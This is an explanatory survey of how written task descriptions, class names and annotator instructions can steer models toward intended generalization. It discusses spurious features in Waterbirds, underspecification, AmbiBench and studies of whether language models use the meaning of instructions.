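# Using task descriptions and annotator instructions to pin down intended generalization

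## What examples leave open and what a written description can add

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples, each an input paired with a label. It has to find a rule that connects inputs to labels and apply it to inputs outside the training set. Several rules usually fit a finite set of examples. The designers normally have one of them in mind, and the behaviour they expect from it on new cases is the intended generalization. Training on the examples alone does not guarantee that the model learns that rule. One possible remedy is side information, meaning anything the model receives besides inputs and labels. Text is the kind designers most often have, since they have usually named the classes and written something about the task before collecting any data.

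### The Waterbirds dataset

Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs that researchers use to test whether an image classifier recognises birds or their backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as the albatross and the mallard, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of images for each combination of label and background, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the same training figures.

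| Group | Training images | Test images | A rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | Right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | Wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | Wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | Right |

Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and uses only the background. It labels 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95.0%. It would score about the same on held-out images with the same mix of groups, so that score would not reveal the problem. On the test set it gets exactly half the images right, misclassifying every waterbird on a land background and every landbird on a water background.

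The background is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Data are confounded when the intended feature and another feature always or nearly always occur together, as bird and background do here. This leads to underdetermination, which means that more than one rule fits the training data and the rules disagree on new cases. A conflict test evaluates a model on the cases where they disagree, such as a mallard among bamboo. Researchers usually report the result as worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handles worst. The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

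Trained networks do better than this, but not by enough. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it labeled every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so the rare groups barely affect it.

The 240 training images that contradict the background rule do not establish that the label depends on the bird, because a model could also fit every image by using the background and memorising those 240 exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that large models tend to do something like this. They trained classifiers of increasing size on Waterbirds, with extra weight on the rare groups. The best small model, which could not fit every training image,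 had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit them all had an error of 42.4% at best. Their explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising few examples, and relying on the background leaves fewer to memorise than relying on the noisier evidence of the bird. In a synthetic version of the task, the harm from size disappeared when they replaced the spurious feature with noise.

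More recent measurements are consistent with this. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared a ResNet-50's training and test accuracy group by group. In the two rare groups, accuracy fell from 47.8% in training to 35.7% in testing for landbirds on water, and from 69.6% to 57.0% for waterbirds on land. In the two common groups, it fell by less than 1.4 points. Switching off three or fewer of the network's channels changed training accuracy by up to 12 points in the rare groups and by about 2 points at most in the common ones. Memorisation is probably only part of the explanation, because the network mislabelled more than half of the landbirds on water even in training.

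*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter version of the dataset, Waterbirds-100%, which has no exceptions in its training set. Every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so nobody could determine from those images and labels alone whether the task is to classify the birds or the scenery.

### Shortcuts, underspecification and missing information

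The problem is older than deep learning and has had many names. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups cases of it under the term "shortcut", meaning a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape fits these pictures, but so does one based on location or on the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. People classify by shape. A plain fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance once the shapes moved. According to the paper, a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design treats all positions alike. The training data fit all three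 rules, so something else had to determine which one the network learned, and in this case it was the architecture.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed how arbitrary that decision can be in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. They retrained vision, medical imaging and language systems, varying only incidental choices such as the random seed. Held-out accuracy stayed the same, but results varied on stress tests, a category of evaluations that includes conflict tests.

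They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the spurious feature carries information that the intended features lack. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Ignoring the ink would have made it less accurate on its own data. Where the bird alone is enough to determine the label, a model can follow the intended rule without losing training accuracy, so a written description only has to help it choose between rules that fit the data equally well. In the ink case, the description would have to outweigh the accuracy gained by using the ink.

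*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines the "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information a dataset provides and the information a model needs to perform as desired. The information that would close the gap depends on the task. For recognizing birds, it would be enough to know that labels refer to shapes and not to background textures, but the same advice would be wrong for traffic signs, where colour matters.

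They also measured how much a standard model overlooks. Each image in their experiment was a collage of four tiles (a handwritten digit, a house-number digit, a garment and a vehicle), and in training the label matched all four. Standard training produced a classifier that scored above 99% when only the handwritten digit predicted the label, but about 50%, or chance, when only one of the other tiles did. By forcing several models to rely on different features, they obtained classifiers for all four tiles. Choosing among those classifiers still required outside information, such as labeled cases from the target setting or an expert's judgement. A written description might also provide this information.

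### Ambiguous tasks and ambiguous inputs

A written description can help when the task is ambiguous, but it does little when the input is ambiguous. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". If the task is to work out whom "her" refers to, the task is clear, but the sentence does not contain the answer. In Waterbirds, the task is ambiguous instead. A photograph of a mallard in a forest contains the information needed to label it, but it is unclear whether the bird or the background should determine the label.

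*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) formally defines ambiguity for written requests. A request is ambiguous when H*, the set of solutions the requester would accept, is a strict subset of H, the set of solutions that meet the stated requirements. Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the request and doesn't depend on how confident the model is. A model can be unsure about a clear task because the task is hard, and it can be completely confident on an ambiguous one, as when it labels birds by their backgrounds.

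### Text as evidence about the rule

Bayesian probability gives a way to work out what a description could contribute:

P(rule | data, text) ∝ P(rule) × P(data | rule) × P(text | rule)

The left-hand side is the probability of a rule once the learner has seen both the examples and the text. The prior, P(rule), is the probability the learner gives the rule before seeing either. P(data | rule) measures how well the rule fits the examples. P(text | rule) is the probability that someone with this rule in mind would write this text. Multiplying the last two terms assumes that the examples and the text are independent once the rule is fixed.

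Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a system on this formula that learns simple video games from its own play and from a previous player's advice. Its candidate rules are short programs describing how a game works. To estimate the text term, the researchers give a language model one candidate set of rules and compute the probability of the exact message received. A warning to avoid yellow objects is more probable under rules in which yellow objects kill the player, so those rules gain weight. The language model doesn't need to imitate human writers accurately, because only the ratios of these probabilities across candidates affect the result.

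How much a description tells us about the intended rule also depends on what the writer was trying to do. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), which uses the same approach to infer a person's hidden preferences, models a speaker who is partly trying to get the right action now and partly describing what they want in general. A remark aimed only at the current case is weaker evidence about the rule for later cases.

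Suppose two rules, "go by the bird" and "go by the background", fit fully confounded data equally well. The learner's prior odds for the bird rule are 1 to 9, because backgrounds are easier to pick up, and the task description is 20 times as likely to come from someone who meant the bird as from someone who meant the background. The odds become (1/9) × 1 × 20 = 20/9, so the description raises the probability of the intended rule from 10% to 20/29, or about 69%. Another ten thousand images of the same kind, without the description, would leave it at 10%, since they would fit both rules equally well. Reaching 95% would require a description 171 times as likely to come from someone who meant the bird. An instruction such as "sort these photographs into two classes" adds nothing, because either rule would explain it equally well.

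The formula describes what an ideal learner could extract from a text, so it is a standard for judging real learners. Ordinary network training does not carry out this calculation, and nobody writes down a network's prior.

### Kinds of text

Written side information ranges from a single word to a long document. The table gives one example of each kind for the bird task. The task description comes from Petryk and colleagues, and the last three examples are invented.

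| Kind of text | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | The word or phrase for a label | "Waterbird" |
| Task description | Text that tells a model what to do or what distinction to draw | "Bird species classification" |
| Annotator instructions | The document that tells human labelers how to label, with definitions and edge cases | "Mark seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds. A mallard in a forest is still a waterbird." |
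| Explanation | A reason attached to one labeled example | "Waterbird, because it has webbed feet and a flat bill" |
| Specification document | A developer's text on how a model should behave, and often why | "Judge the animal and not the scenery, since users will photograph birds in unusual places." |

### Three premises

The argument that such text can secure the intended generalization rests on three premises. Each of them can fail while the other two hold.

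The text has to distinguish the candidate rules. Researchers can check this without training a model by giving careful readers the text and asking them to label cases where the rules give different labels. If the readers split, or agree on the unintended answer, the text does not convey the intended rule. For example, a reader could take the class name "waterbird" to mean any bird on water. A list of species removes that reading.

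Even when the words are clear to people, the model also has to connect them to the right features. Failure on images with no conflicting cues, such as birds on a plain grey background, would show that it had not. Petryk and colleagues suspected a weakness of this kind in CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, because "landbird" and "waterbird" are rare in that data. They used the more common word "bird" instead, but CLIP still sometimes matched it to the wrong part of the picture.

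Finally, the text has to govern behaviour where the rules disagree. This premise would be false if a model sorted birds perfectly on grey backgrounds but still went by the scenery when bird and scenery conflict. It would also be false if changing the text, with the training images held fixed, left the model's answers on conflict cases unchanged. Petryk and colleagues ran a test close to this on Waterbirds-100%. They kept the training images, replaced the phrases about birds with phrases such as "landscape", and scored the model on naming the background. It beat a network trained without text by 2.2 points on average across the groups and by 7.3 points on the worst group. The text did shift behaviour, but in an easy direction, because the network without text already named the background correctly 86.75% of the time.

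## Instructions against examples in a controlled test

The benefit of a task description is hard to measure with photographs, because nobody can list every feature in them that might predict the label. Tamkin and colleagues built AmbiBench, a much simpler test for language models in which each sentence has two features, either of which could decide the label. They could then indicate the intended feature with an instruction or with further examples, and compare the results. Earlier experiments with irrelevant and misleading instructions had suggested that models make little use of an instruction's content, but the tasks in those experiments were not ambiguous.

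### How AmbiBench works

The benchmark has six tasks in three pairs. Each task is to detect one feature of a sentence and answer X or Y. The sentences come from templates filled in from short word lists.

| Pair of features | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Human or animal; indoors or outdoors | The duck is in the canyon. |
| Religious or secular leader; "he" or "she" | She is in the museum with the rabbi. |
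| Proper or common noun; negated or not | Noam Chomsky was not in the theatre. |

The model receives everything in its prompt, and its weights do not change. Here is a prompt assembled from the benchmark's templates:

```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains a reference to an animal and 'Y' otherwise.

The duck is in the canyon
>X
The critic is in the museum
>Y
The horse is in the theatre
>
```

The two labeled examples are confounded because the duck is an animal outdoors and the critic is a human indoors, so the labels could depend on whether the sentence mentions an animal or on where it takes place. The last sentence is a conflict test, since the horse is an animal (X) but the theatre is indoors (Y). The instruction in the first line settles the answer by naming the relevant feature. The uninformative version replaces "a reference to an animal" with "a [category withheld]" and is otherwise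 identical.

### What one sentence did

Tamkin and colleagues gave each model 720 prompts with each kind of instruction, randomizing the features, the letters and the order of the examples. The models dated from 2022 or earlier. Most were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in several sizes, some further trained on human feedback (answers that people had written or rated). For comparison, 51 people answered one prompt each with instructions that did not name the feature, and 33 others answered one each with instructions that did.

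With the feature withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%. Some models trained without human feedback scored lower because they often gave answers other than X or Y. No one could average above 50% across a pair of tasks, because the correct answer to the same prompt is X in one task and Y in the other.

People nevertheless scored 100% on the negation task without an instruction. The researchers suggest that negation stands out to people and not to models. In Bayesian terms, people's prior for the negation rule was high enough that they didn't need the instruction. But the same prior would make them fail the proper-noun task, because the two tasks have identical prompts when the category is withheld, so a strong prior helps only if the designer intended the rule it favours. The sample was also small, with 51 participants spread over six tasks, or eight or nine per task.

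When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. The two largest GPT-3 models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did almost as well. All the other models did relatively poorly, including a 175-billion-parameter model trained without human feedback and smaller models trained with it. So neither size nor human feedback was enough on its own. The instruction clearly distinguished the two rules, so the weaker models must have failed either to connect its words to the right feature or to act on them, but their scores do not show which.

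### How quickly examples remove the ambiguity

In a second experiment, the instruction never named the feature. Instead, the prompt contained up to 20 labeled examples in which the two features varied independently. One can calculate how quickly such examples should identify the intended task.

There are four candidate rules, because either feature could decide the label and each could go with either letter. The first example fixes the letters and leaves one rule per feature. If a duck in a canyon is X, then either animals are X or outdoor places are X. A second sentence with an animal outdoors or a human indoors fits both of these rules. A sentence with an animal indoors or a human outdoors fits only one. Each kind comes up half the time, so each further example excludes the wrong feature with probability one half. The probability that the task is still ambiguous after n examples is therefore

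P(ambiguous after n examples) = (1/2)^(n−1)

On average, it takes three examples to identify the intended task. The researchers compared models with a "Bayesian oracle" that guesses until the examples identify the task and answers perfectly after that. A full Bayesian learner would do better, because even while unsure it would correctly answer the half of new sentences on which the two remaining rules agree.

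| Examples seen | Task still ambiguous | Oracle's accuracy on the next sentence | Full Bayesian learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

An instruction that names the feature and the letter picks out one of the four rules before the learner sees any examples. Without the instruction, identifying the rule with 95% certainty takes six random examples. That number depends on how often the two features disagree. If they agreed in 95% of the examples, as bird and background do in the Waterbirds training set, an ideal learner with the same four candidate rules would need 60 examples. If they always agreed, no number of examples would be enough.

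Both the models and the people did much worse than the oracle. The best models, again the largest ones with human feedback, did better than the 96 participants, 16 for each feature. People performed about as well as some of the models without human feedback. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best models superhuman, since participants may have become tired or distracted over 20 examples. Still, a one-sentence instruction helped the people in these experiments much more than several examples did.

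The researchers also asked the two best models to name the withheld category after 20 examples. The models sometimes succeeded with religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four features. Asking a model which rule it has learned is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

### Fine-tuning on ambiguous prompts

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that human feedback had helped because the data used for that training included ambiguous instructions accompanied by examples. OpenAI had not released the data, so the researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 model without human feedback. They trained it on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks, with 4 to 20 examples in each prompt, and tested it on the other two. They did this three times, holding out a different pair of tasks each time.

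Both features varied in the ambiguous training prompts, but only one varied in the control prompts, so a control prompt might mention both humans and animals but only indoor places. After training on ambiguous prompts, the model matched text-davinci-002 on all three held-out pairs and appeared to do better over the first eight examples. Training on the control prompts brought no improvement.

A likely reason is that a model can solve a control prompt by attending to whatever changes from one sentence to the next. When both features change, it has to compare the examples to see which feature goes with the letters. The model never saw the test features during fine-tuning, so it seems to have learned to compare examples this way and not just to use particular features. However, the result concerns how models use examples and does not show that the same training would make them better at following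 instructions. The held-out tasks also had the same overall form as the training tasks.

### Beyond templates and two candidate rules

AmbiBench's sentences are artificial, and a learner only has to choose between two features. Real tasks can have many more candidates. If every wrong feature varied independently of the right one, each would still fit n examples with probability (1/2)^(n−1). With 1,000 wrong features, about one would still fit after 11 examples on average. A single instruction could still exclude them all, but its wording would have to rule out far more alternatives.

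In a more realistic trial, Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two examples of a command that creates online storage. Both were for people with Japanese names and placed the storage in Japan. For people with other names, the model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes used a new one. It changed the location far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name from a given group made the model's answers for that group almost perfect.

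In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison on natural text such as film reviews and online comments. Each prompt held 16 examples in which the usual label, such as positive or negative, always coincided with another feature, such as the length of the text. They scored the models on 1,200 cases where the two conflicted. They either added an instruction naming the intended feature or replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule.

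| Model and intended feature | Confounded examples only | With an instruction | With eight clarifying examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, usual label | 59.1% | 71.3% | 68.5% |
| text-davinci-002, other feature | 30.5% | 54.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-3 without instruction tuning, usual label | 39.5% | 41.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-3 without instruction tuning, other feature | 46.9% | 44.5% | 65.5% |

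One instruction helped text-davinci-002, which had learned to follow instructions, slightly more than eight clarifying examples did. An ideal learner choosing between the two rules would have needed only one such example, so the model also used the examples poorly. The instruction barely helped the other model.

The averages hide large differences between features. On a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the instruction raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 28.7% to 70.7% when the intended feature was whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. When the feature was whether the two sentences shared the same words, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 35.4%. On reviews, the model kept answering by sentiment even when instructions and clarifying examples both pointed to punctuation. These are old models, but the result shows that clearly naming a feature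 may not be enough to overcome a strong prior for another.

### How many examples an instruction is worth

In other experiments, one instruction replaced many more than six or eight examples. *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes a robot controller that learned each new task from one demonstration and one sentence. A controller without the sentence needed fine-tuning on 50 further demonstrations per task to match it. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) found in *Programming by Backprop* that one instruction in a language model's fine-tuning data could replace up to 100 worked examples, although models carried out such instructions less reliably than instructions in the prompt.

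In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) explain why these figures vary so much. They measure a description by the number of additional examples that would reduce a learner's error by the same amount. Its value depends on how specific it is and how likely it is to concern the right task. In their main illustration, a learner estimates five unknown quantities from noisy examples. A highly specific description is worth about 106 examples if it is certain to apply, but only 4.7 if there is a one in ten chance that it belongs to a different task.

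Without examples, making an uncertain description more specific barely helps, because the learner cannot check whether the description applies. If it applies with probability p, the expected squared error cannot fall below 1 − p² of its starting value, or 19% when p is 0.9. Examples remove this limit by letting the learner check. After 100 examples, the same uncertain description is worth another 83.5 examples.

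Nguyen and colleagues then tested six language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. Each prompt listed numbers scattered around a hidden average and asked for the next one. An added sentence described the normal distribution the average was drawn from. The most precise version of this sentence would help an ideal learner as much as 34.6 examples. With reasoning off, none of the five models they could test this way got even a third of that benefit. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got the full benefit.

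When the prompt added that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, the sentence's ideal value fell to 5.0 examples. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 again matched this with reasoning, but without reasoning they got only about 1 example's worth from the sentence. So some recent models can weigh a description against examples almost ideally, at least when the prompt states the description's precision and reliability as numbers, which ordinary instructions seldom do.

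Text and examples can also each supply information the other lacks. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a robot-learning method for instructions such as "Stay away", which doesn't specify what to avoid. The researchers give GPT-5 the instruction, a human demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends away from a table, the model can infer that the person meant the table.

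### Examples that contradict the instruction

AmbiBench's labeled examples never contradict its informative instructions. Two 2026 studies tested what happens when later text does.

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it were another, using 870 word pairs. In their example, "letter" means "mouse", and the model must complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and gray. The instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%. When a single sentence using "mouse" in its ordinary sense followed the instruction, the model again favored "mouse". Without the instruction, such sentences had little effect, so the model was not simply repeating a recent word.

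In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) instructed 13 models to answer every question in a certain way, then inserted between 1 and 50 earlier replies in which the model appeared to have done something else. In one set of tests, the instruction required the same phrase every time, such as "USA", while the inserted replies all gave a different one, such as "EU". Averaged over all numbers of inserted replies, models followed the instruction 27% of the time, with individual models ranging from 1% to 99%. After three contrary replies, only six of the 13 still followed it more than half the time.

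Models followed the instruction more often, 43% of the time on average, when it called for a full response, such as a translation into Russian after earlier replies in French. Claude Opus 4.6 followed these instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.2 57%, and reasoning raised GPT-5.2's figure to 92%. Follow-up tests on three models suggest that the variety of the replies made the difference. Sorting questions into "science" or "humanities" requires a model to read each question, but earlier one-word answers swayed models about as easily as earlier fixed phrases did. AmbiBench also asks for one-letter answers, so its format may make instructions look weaker against examples than they would be in tasks with longer responses.

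## Whether language models use the meaning of an instruction

The models that used AmbiBench's instructions well had all learned from human feedback. Such training usually builds on instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a language model on many tasks, each with a written instruction. Tuned models do much better on new tasks than untuned ones, but they could make this gain without using most of an instruction's content.

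### How instruction tuning works

Several of the experiments below use Super-NaturalInstructions, which has 757 training tasks in English, each with a definition written by a person. Under one definition, the model is given two pieces of text and should answer "Text one" or "Text two" to identify the simpler one. A training case consists of the task's definition, usually a couple of worked examples, a new input and the correct output.

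The model reads everything except the output and predicts the output token by token, a token being a word or part of one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | definition, examples, x, y₍<t₎)

where x is the new input, yₜ is the t-th token of the correct output and y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls whenever the correct output becomes more probable, whichever part of the prompt the model used to predict it.

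Researchers then test the model on held-out tasks, which were not in the training set (Super-NaturalInstructions has 119). The weights stay fixed, and the model receives a new definition, the examples and an input. A good score shows that something the model learned carries over to new tasks. It could be the ability to follow a definition, but it could also be answering in the right format or recognising a familiar kind of problem from its input.

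Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, estimated how much the format contributes. They tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) on one example per training task. On held-out classification tasks, the share of its answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%. Its accuracy rose from 12.78% to 43%, close to the 42.6% expected from picking a permitted label at random.

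If a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, getting 42.6% of those right, its score is k + (1 − k) × 0.426. A score of 43% then means k is less than 1%. With 200 cases per task the score reached 52%, which means k is about 16%. A model can also score below its ability because its answers are in the wrong format. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34% on the same tasks, below random guessing, but 51% when Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted labels.

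### Misleading and irrelevant templates

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models bad instructions to test more directly whether the models use an instruction's meaning. Their main task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two sentences.

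| Kind of template | Wording added to the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes |
| Null | None |

The models received between 0 and 256 labeled examples. The smaller models trained on them, while GPT-3 received them in its prompt. With examples, every model learned about as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones. The effect of misleading templates varied by model. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0 learned as well from moderately misleading templates as from instructive ones, but more slowly from extremely misleading ones. The small model ALBERT showed the opposite pattern. Models did much worse overall with null templates, so they weren't simply ignoring the added text.

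These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. The labels always came from the inference task, so it would be sensible for a learner to rely on 32 labeled examples over a strange question about sports news. The results without examples are stronger evidence. T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, did distinguish between the kinds of template on average. But it scored 78% on inference when the template's question was whether the second sentence was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question correctly would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

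The words used for the answers mattered more than the templates. With 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the sentence followed and "no" meant that it didn't than when the two words were swapped. Models also learned faster from an irrelevant template with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from an instructive template with "cat" and "dog". A person could work out what "cat" and "dog" meant from a few examples.

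### The same prompts given to people

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly at inference with irrelevant or misleading instructions. They later tested this with two colleagues in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). The study collected 597 responses online and kept 504 after excluding people who answered too quickly. They counted only each person's first answer, so nobody could learn the task from earlier questions.

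For the misleading templates, the researchers chose sentences for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers. This makes each item a conflict test, because the answer shows which task the reader was doing. In one item, a passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the question is whether the passage shares many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is yes, but the answer to the inference task is no, because the sentence doesn't follow from the passage.

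People mostly followed misleading instructions. When a template was a question about whether two texts had the same meaning, participants answered that question and scored 0% on inference. On the same items, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on inference, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. Across all the misleading templates, though, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did. Results varied widely between templates.

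People still did the inference task when the template was irrelevant. They scored 79% when the template was a complaint about English inflections, compared with 67% to 83% for the four models. When people see a passage followed by a short sentence and a choice between "yes" and "no", they apparently assume they should judge whether the sentence is true. Good performance with an irrelevant template is therefore not evidence that a model reads differently from a person. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that inference may be an unusually natural default and that other tasks could give different results.

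They also ran a small pilot in which undergraduates answered 32 questions and were told after each one whether their answer was correct for the inference task. A participant given a paraphrasing instruction soon worked out the inference task from this feedback. One participant given a grammar instruction did too, but another given a grammar instruction became confused and scored much lower. People, too, can come to trust examples over an instruction that contradicts them.

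Only the part of the original criticism about misleading instructions still holds. When the input already suggests the task, an instruction adds little, even for a model that understands instructions perfectly. Tests can reveal an instruction's effect only if the task is ambiguous, as in AmbiBench, or if the instruction specifies a task other than the obvious one.

### Deleting parts of a task definition

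The templates were single sentences, but a task definition can run to a paragraph. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) sorted the text of the definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions into eight kinds of content, such as descriptions of the input, lists of labels and explanations of what the labels mean. They then removed one or more kinds from every definition, retrained the models and tested them on tasks not used in training. The prompt always included two worked examples. The table gives scores on classification tasks, from 0 to 100, for how closely the output matches the reference answer.

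| Definition in training and testing | T5-Large (770 million parameters) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Without additional details and constraints | 62.0 | 66.7 |
| Without any label information | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| Same words in random order | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| None | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| Replaced by a form listing category, domain, type of reasoning and labels | 59.3 | 73.4 |

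Removing the label information lowered T5-XL's performance about as much as removing the whole definition. Yin and colleagues conclude that input descriptions and additional constraints are not important. That fits T5-Large, which did slightly better without them, but T5-XL lost 5.9 points without the input descriptions and 4.1 without the extra details. Input descriptions may be partly redundant, since the model receives the input itself and two examples of it.

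A second result shows that meaning did matter in one respect. When a task used label words that had appeared in training, removing the list of labels made no difference, but removing the explanations of what they meant lowered scores by 13.2 points. When the label words were new, removing the list lowered scores by 15.9 points and removing the explanations by 6.1. The researchers suggest that the models used the explanations to tell apart the different meanings a familiar label can have. For example, "yes" might mean that one sentence follows from another or that a review is positive, depending on the task.

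Yin and colleagues also shortened definitions automatically, deleting a phrase whenever its removal didn't reduce a trained model's score on 100 cases. For T5-XL, this left 41% of the words, and the model's score on other cases from the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The shortened definitions were often ungrammatical, and they kept 80% of the label explanations but about a third of the basic input descriptions.

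For classification tasks, Kung and Peng cut each definition down to a list of possible answers. For tasks with free-text answers, they removed the definition and left only the worked examples. T5-Large did almost as well when trained and tested on these simplified instructions as on the originals. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 59.2% to 56.6% on classification, and from 48.8 to 45.8 on a text-overlap measure for the other tasks.

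This shows that a model can reach nearly the same score without the rest of the definition. A model trained on full instructions may still use them. Kung and Peng found some evidence of this in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on a wide range of instructions, which they tested without further training. Stripping the definitions lowered its score on classification tasks from 45.1% to 41.7%, but its score on free-text tasks fell further, from 44.4 to 34.8. A list of labels gives a good deal of information about a classification task, but an open-ended task has no such list.

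### Contrary instructions in recent models

More recent studies keep a familiar input and change the instruction so that the usual response becomes wrong. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, did this with five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They gave the models both normal instructions and contrary ones, which told the models to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They wrote three versions of each instruction and turned reasoning off.

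Their main measure is a failure rate:

P(usual answer under the contrary instruction | correct answer under the normal one)

It counts only questions the model can answer, so that a lack of knowledge isn't mistaken for following the instruction. The table shows the averages for school reading questions with four options and for short film reviews.

| Parameters | Reading questions, normal accuracy | Reading questions, failure rate | Film reviews, normal accuracy | Film reviews, failure rate |
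|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 89.1% | 36.8% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 8.6% |

The model with 2 billion parameters answered most reading questions correctly, then gave the same answer 98% of the time when told to get them wrong. Its normal accuracy did not reveal this problem. The largest model usually complied, failing to give a wrong answer on only 4.2% of the reading questions. Random choice would fail 25% of the time, so the model was identifying the correct option and avoiding it. The input was the same in both conditions, so the instruction must have caused the change.

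Even so, wording made a large difference for mid-sized models. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings of the same instruction. Larger models didn't always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the failure rate rose from 5.2% in the 9-billion-parameter model to 17.7% in the largest.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests larger models and more kinds of habit, using 1,012 questions in English and Chinese that go against the conventions of fine-tuning data. One asks for ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs, and another for ten answers of which exactly five are correct. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 out of 100, GPT-5 73.7 and Claude 4 Opus 67.2. The *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), which describes a later model from ByteDance,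 reports scores between 70.2 and 80.6 for five models. ByteDance also helped create the benchmark.

These totals understate how well the models follow contrary instructions. In one of the eight categories, the questions are flawed, such as a sum with no correct answer among its options, and the model has to point out the flaw without being told to look for one. Claude 4 Opus scored 29.6 in that category, but 90.3 when told to give wrong answers.

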